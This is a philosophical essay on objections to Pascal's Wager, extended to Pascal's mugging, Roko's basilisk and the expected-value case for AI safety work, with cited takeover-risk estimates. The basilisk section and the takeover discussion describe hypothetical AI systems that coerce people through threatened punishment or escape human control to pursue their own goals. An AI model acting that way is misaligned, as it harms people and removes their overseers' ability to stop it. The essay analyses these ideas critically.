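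This is a case of the many-gods objection, that Pascal considered one God and ignored the others. Diderot remarked that an imam "could reason just as well this way". James imagined the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, offering infinite happiness to anyone who acknowledged him. Voltaire's eighteenth-century editors observed in a note to his remark that we would have to practise every religion not proved false, all at once. Defenders reply that some Gods are likelier than others. Jeff Jordan sets aside outlandish ones that have no tradition behind them, while Schlesinger and William Lycan favour an absolutely perfect God as the simplest hypothesis. The Mahdi's offer did not tempt James because he had no inclination to believe it, but Golding warns that this does not answer the objection, because a God may be possible, and so belong in the decision table, even if nobody is tempted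 to worship him. The appeal to simplicity also does little to rule out the punishing God, because a perfect being might well care about motives.

### A God who cares about conduct

Voltaire's editors thought one wager reasonable. They suggested that people live morally, since they will probably be happier for it and would otherwise risk punishment if there is a God who avenges crime. They pointed out that this bet makes sense only if people can escape punishment without believing. Smilansky goes further and argues that, with a God like this, becoming religious could make things worse.

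Many people who profess to believe in an all-knowing God who severely punishes theft and adultery nevertheless steal or have affairs, year after year. He argues that weakness of will is a poor explanation, because the same people control themselves when their spouses might find out. He concludes that many of them don't really believe, or believe only faintly. In that case their prayers, the religious upbringing they give their children and their condemnation of other people are all pretence. A secular adulterer deceives his wife, but a religious one also deceives everybody about what sort of person he is. A God who cares about conduct would probably treat the religious adulterer more harshly, so anyone who fears that he may go badly wrong would do better to stay secular.

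Smilansky acknowledges that the bet would change if religion made people behave much better. Suppose God imposes a penalty of 100 units on a secular offender and 150 on a religious one, and a secular person has a 20% chance of offending seriously. The expected penalty for a secular life is then 20 units. If religion lowers the chance of offending to 15%, the expected penalty for a religious life is 22.5 units, and the secular life is the better bet, as Smilansky advises. If religion lowers it to 10%, the penalty falls to 15 units and the religious life is better. The evidence can't settle which percentage is closer to the truth. Smilansky finds the research on crime inconclusive and concedes that religious people report somewhat less infidelity. He also mentions that most American prisoners are religious, but Lebens and Statman reply that many of them may have broken the law only once or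 twice, and that some may have found religion in prison.

Lebens and Statman think Smilansky has to treat hypocrisy as a vice that outweighs almost everything else. Otherwise, they argue, he cannot explain why God would prefer people to have no relationship with him merely to spare them the added fault of hypocrisy when they do wrong. They add that if hypocrisy were that bad, the safest life would be that of an open egoist, who professes no standards and so cannot fall short of them. Smilansky denies that he is committed to this view of hypocrisy.

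They also doubt that religious wrongdoers are usually frauds, and think weak faith and self-deception are more likely explanations. They retell a Talmudic story in which the first-century rabbi Yochanan ben Zakkai, on his deathbed, wishes that his students might fear God as much as they fear other people. When the students are surprised that he asks for so little, he replies that people who commit a crime hope only that nobody will see them. This seems to describe most sinners better than Smilansky's picture of lifelong impostors does.

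Lebens and Statman are less convincing when they object that the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam cares about worship as well as morality. A wagerer has to consider any God who might exist, and a God who cares mainly about conduct is at least as credible as one who would exclude Peter.

Smilansky's bettor also has a questionable motive, since he chooses the secular life to stay out of trouble with God. Smilansky answers that Pascal's Wager by nature involves this sort of calculation. He adds that a person who fears he may sin, and does not want to be a fraud as well, is choosing the moral path, which God will presumably appreciate. Lebens and Statman reply that anyone who leaves religion only to escape God's anger will profess secular values he doesn't hold, and so will still be a hypocrite. But the maxim they quote in connection with Pascal would help the bettor too, since after some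 years he might sincerely hold the values he began by imitating. If God overlooks a selfish start in people who take up religion, it is hard to see why he would hold one against people who give it up.

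## Does the objection apply to Pascal's mugging and to arguments about AI risk?

Some secular arguments resemble Pascal's Wager in that a tiny chance of an enormous gain or loss seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Pascal's mugging is the best known, and some critics think the case for reducing the risk from AI is another. Nobody appears to have applied Penelhum's objection to either.

### The mugger's offer

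In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars. That number is vastly larger than a tower of exponents (3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3, and so on) about 7.6 trillion layers tall. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but even if the chance that he isn't were a decimal point followed by millions of zeros and then a 1, the expected number of deaths would still be unimaginably large.

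Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote the case as a dialogue, with an offer in place of the threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep such a promise at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet. The wallet holds 10 livres, and Pascal thinks the mugger is much less likely to return with 20,000. So far his defence works, because he finds larger promises less believable.

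The mugger then claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal gives a chance of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the man has these powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. This loses him the wallet, because he has now named a probability that stays the same whatever the mugger promises. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the sums are easy:

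- A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 1 day, and Pascal breaks even.
- A promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of 100 days, and Pascal comes out 99 days ahead.

The mugger's victim could have kept lowering the probability instead. If he always gave a promise of N happy days a chance below 1 in N, no offer would be worth the wallet. Yudkowsky doubted that a principled reasoner could do this. Under one standard rule, a hypothesis becomes less probable the longer the description it needs, but the huge number "3↑↑↑↑3" takes only a few characters to write. The stakes can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that followed such a rule strictly. He himself would not have paid the mugger, though he admitted that he couldn't say exactly why.

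Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" reply, modelled on the many-gods objection. The mugger draws attention to one remote chance of a great reward, but refusing him might carry equally remote chances of equally great rewards. Yudkowsky thought that this kind of reply defeated the original wager, since infinite rewards are all the same size and cancel out. Finite rewards cancel only if their probabilities match exactly, and with stakes this large, even a tiny difference in probability determines which option is better. The mugger's promise is very weak evidence that paying is the better option, but it is hard to see why it should be no evidence.

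Unlike the wager, the mugging involves no infinite values, so the victim can't use doubts about infinity as a reason to refuse. The mugger also wants only money and doesn't care what his victim believes, and this difference matters more for Penelhum's objection.

### Paying without approving

The complicity objection is that taking the wager means siding with an unjust divine policy. It applies only if someone hands out rewards or penalties unjustly and the act in question puts one on his side. Yudkowsky's mugger meets the first condition, since he threatens to kill people over five dollars. But paying him doesn't put one on his side, just as parents who pay a ransom don't take the kidnapper's side and may hate him for the rest of their lives. Pascal's convert, by contrast, ends up worshipping the God whose policy she once thought unfair.

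The last step of Penelhum's argument also fails here. He held that prudence doesn't override morality, which counts against a wagerer who seeks her own happiness. But someone who gives the mugger five dollars is trying to save other people. If the threat were real, a man who refused because he wouldn't deal with criminals would be putting his own moral purity ahead of a great many lives. Paying may encourage more muggers, which is a good reason to refuse in ordinary life. But that is a prediction about consequences, so it belongs in the expected utility calculation, where 3↑↑↑↑3 deaths will far outweigh it.

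If the mugger instead asked his victim to spend a year learning to think it right to kill strangers when nobody pays to save them, the demand would be very like Pascal's programme of masses and holy water. Penelhum's worry about approval would then apply, although the lives at stake would still make the demand hard to refuse.

Bostrom's Pascal does ask whether the deal is legitimate, since he is trying to be a good Christian. The mugger replies that it is like foreign trade, and that the currency will help a great many orphans in the Seventh Dimension, where he comes from. Nobody seems to lose by this. One might object that a person who can create 1,000 quadrillion happy days should not reserve them for people who can pay, much as Grumball's owner of the food pile should not hoard it. But one can buy bread from a hoarder without approving of hoarding. The motive objection, that a good God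 would not reward belief sought for gain, doesn't apply either, because the mugger openly relies on Pascal's self-interest.

### Roko's basilisk

Roko's basilisk is a closer parallel to the wager. It is an imagined future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it. The idea began in a 2010 forum post. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a scholarly article, describes the uproar and anxiety that followed on the forum and discusses what the idea owes to older religious arguments. The Conversation also treats it as a variation on Pascal's Wager.

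Like the God of the wager, the basilisk treats people according to how they responded to a being they could not observe. It would punish someone who heard the story and honestly concluded that it was nonsense, and that person is in the same position as the honest unbeliever in the wager. Quinn's defence of God, that he only withholds a gift nobody has earned, would not work for the basilisk, because the basilisk inflicts a punishment.

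The moral case against helping the basilisk is stronger than the case against wagering. Grumball argued that refusing the wager would not change God's policy, whereas if everyone refuses to build the basilisk, it can't punish anybody. Penelhum had to connect the wagerer to the injustice through her approval of it, but an engineer who loathes the basilisk and works on it out of fear still helps cause the punishments. Her motive doesn't stop the bet from working, since her code may run as well as that of a devoted engineer.

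Few people should need a moral reason to refuse, though. Once the basilisk existed, punishing those who hadn't helped would not make it exist any sooner. It might still punish them, because a threat influences people only if they expect it to be carried out, but nobody knows enough about how a superintelligent AI would make decisions to predict this with any confidence. A different AI might just as easily punish the people who had helped.

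### Is the case for reducing AI risk a mugging?

People made wager-like arguments about dangerous technology long before the current debate about AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from the 1970s, whose proponent wanted a total ban on recombinant DNA research if there was "even the smallest possibility" that it might create a killer strain of bacteria. Such a standard would ban nearly everything, including research that might prevent a plague.

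The suspicion that arguments about humanity's future work in the same way has some basis. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tries to persuade a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to "plausible facts about the long-term future" and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, not to magic. If 10²⁴ people could live in the future, and buying the pint has a 1 in 10²¹ chance of saving them all from never existing, then buying it saves 1,000 lives in expectation, which is more than any charity can save for the same price.

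Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that people had become too quick to see Pascal's Wager in any argument that mentioned a large payoff. In his view, the wager fails because the probability is tiny and there are equally tiny chances of the opposite payoff. He thought people simply assumed that other arguments with large stakes had these faults too. He was mostly defending cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope of reviving them later, but his point applies to AI as well.

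Some prominent researchers do not think the probability of an AI catastrophe is tiny. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*), though he judged the current risks to be low (Maxwell 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*). Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on human ratings and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a lecture in Toronto in November (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Asked about the next year alone, he said, speaking as a private citizen, that the risk was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI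 board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The two men were estimating different things. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" and people can no longer stop them. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but a takeover could leave survivors.

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair reason to be careful about how much weight to give the number, since there are no past AI takeovers to count. But it doesn't make the argument a mugging. Even if Hubinger's estimate is a hundred times too high, the chance is still about 1 in 1,000, which is 10 trillion times the chance that Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger.

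A better reason for suspicion is that what matters most to someone deciding whether to work on the problem is the chance that her own work will prevent a catastrophe, which is bound to be much smaller than the chance of a catastrophe. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026) discusses the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman's decision to move into AI safety. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. This counts only people alive today. If 1,000 mathematicians contributed equally, each would lower the risk by one in a million and save about 8,000 lives in expectation.

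People do act on chances as small as one in a million. Many vote, for example, although a single ballot hardly ever decides an election. Safety work can be worthwhile for the same reason if the 0.1% figure is roughly right, but Gowers offers it only as a hypothetical. If the true figure were a billion times smaller, all 1,000 mathematicians together would save less than a hundredth of a life in expectation. They might have other reasons to continue, but if they counted 10²⁴ future people to make the expected benefit large again, they would be arguing like the man in the pub.

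### Nobody to side with

Even if some arguments for reducing AI risk are muggings, Penelhum's objection doesn't apply to the ordinary ones, because they don't present survival as a reward for belief. If safety research prevents a catastrophe, people who honestly dismissed the danger survive along with the researchers, whereas Penelhum complained that the God of the wager denies honest unbelievers the benefit that believers receive. The motive objection doesn't apply either. Most people who make the argument are concerned about others as well as themselves, and a safety technique may work equally well whatever its inventor's motives.

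The complicity objection does bear somewhat on the narrower decision of whether to take a job at a company building the technology. Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought researchers inside these companies see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Hubinger agreed about the danger but stayed at Anthropic, and said he believed the company was trying its best.

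A researcher might share Coxon's view of the companies but think she could lower the risk of extinction by one in a million if she joined one to work on safety. By the calculation, she should join. Someone could object, much as Penelhum did, that she would be siding with an organisation she believes is wronging people. Unlike Pascal's convert, who cannot keep his opinion of God, she can keep her opinion of the company while she works there. But a few years among colleagues who think the race is justified might change her mind, much as masses and holy water were supposed to change the unbeliever's.

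Penelhum's principle that prudence doesn't override morality won't settle the matter for her, because the 8,000 lives she expects to save also give her a moral reason. The principle would settle the matter if she expected to have no effect on the risk and mainly wanted the salary.
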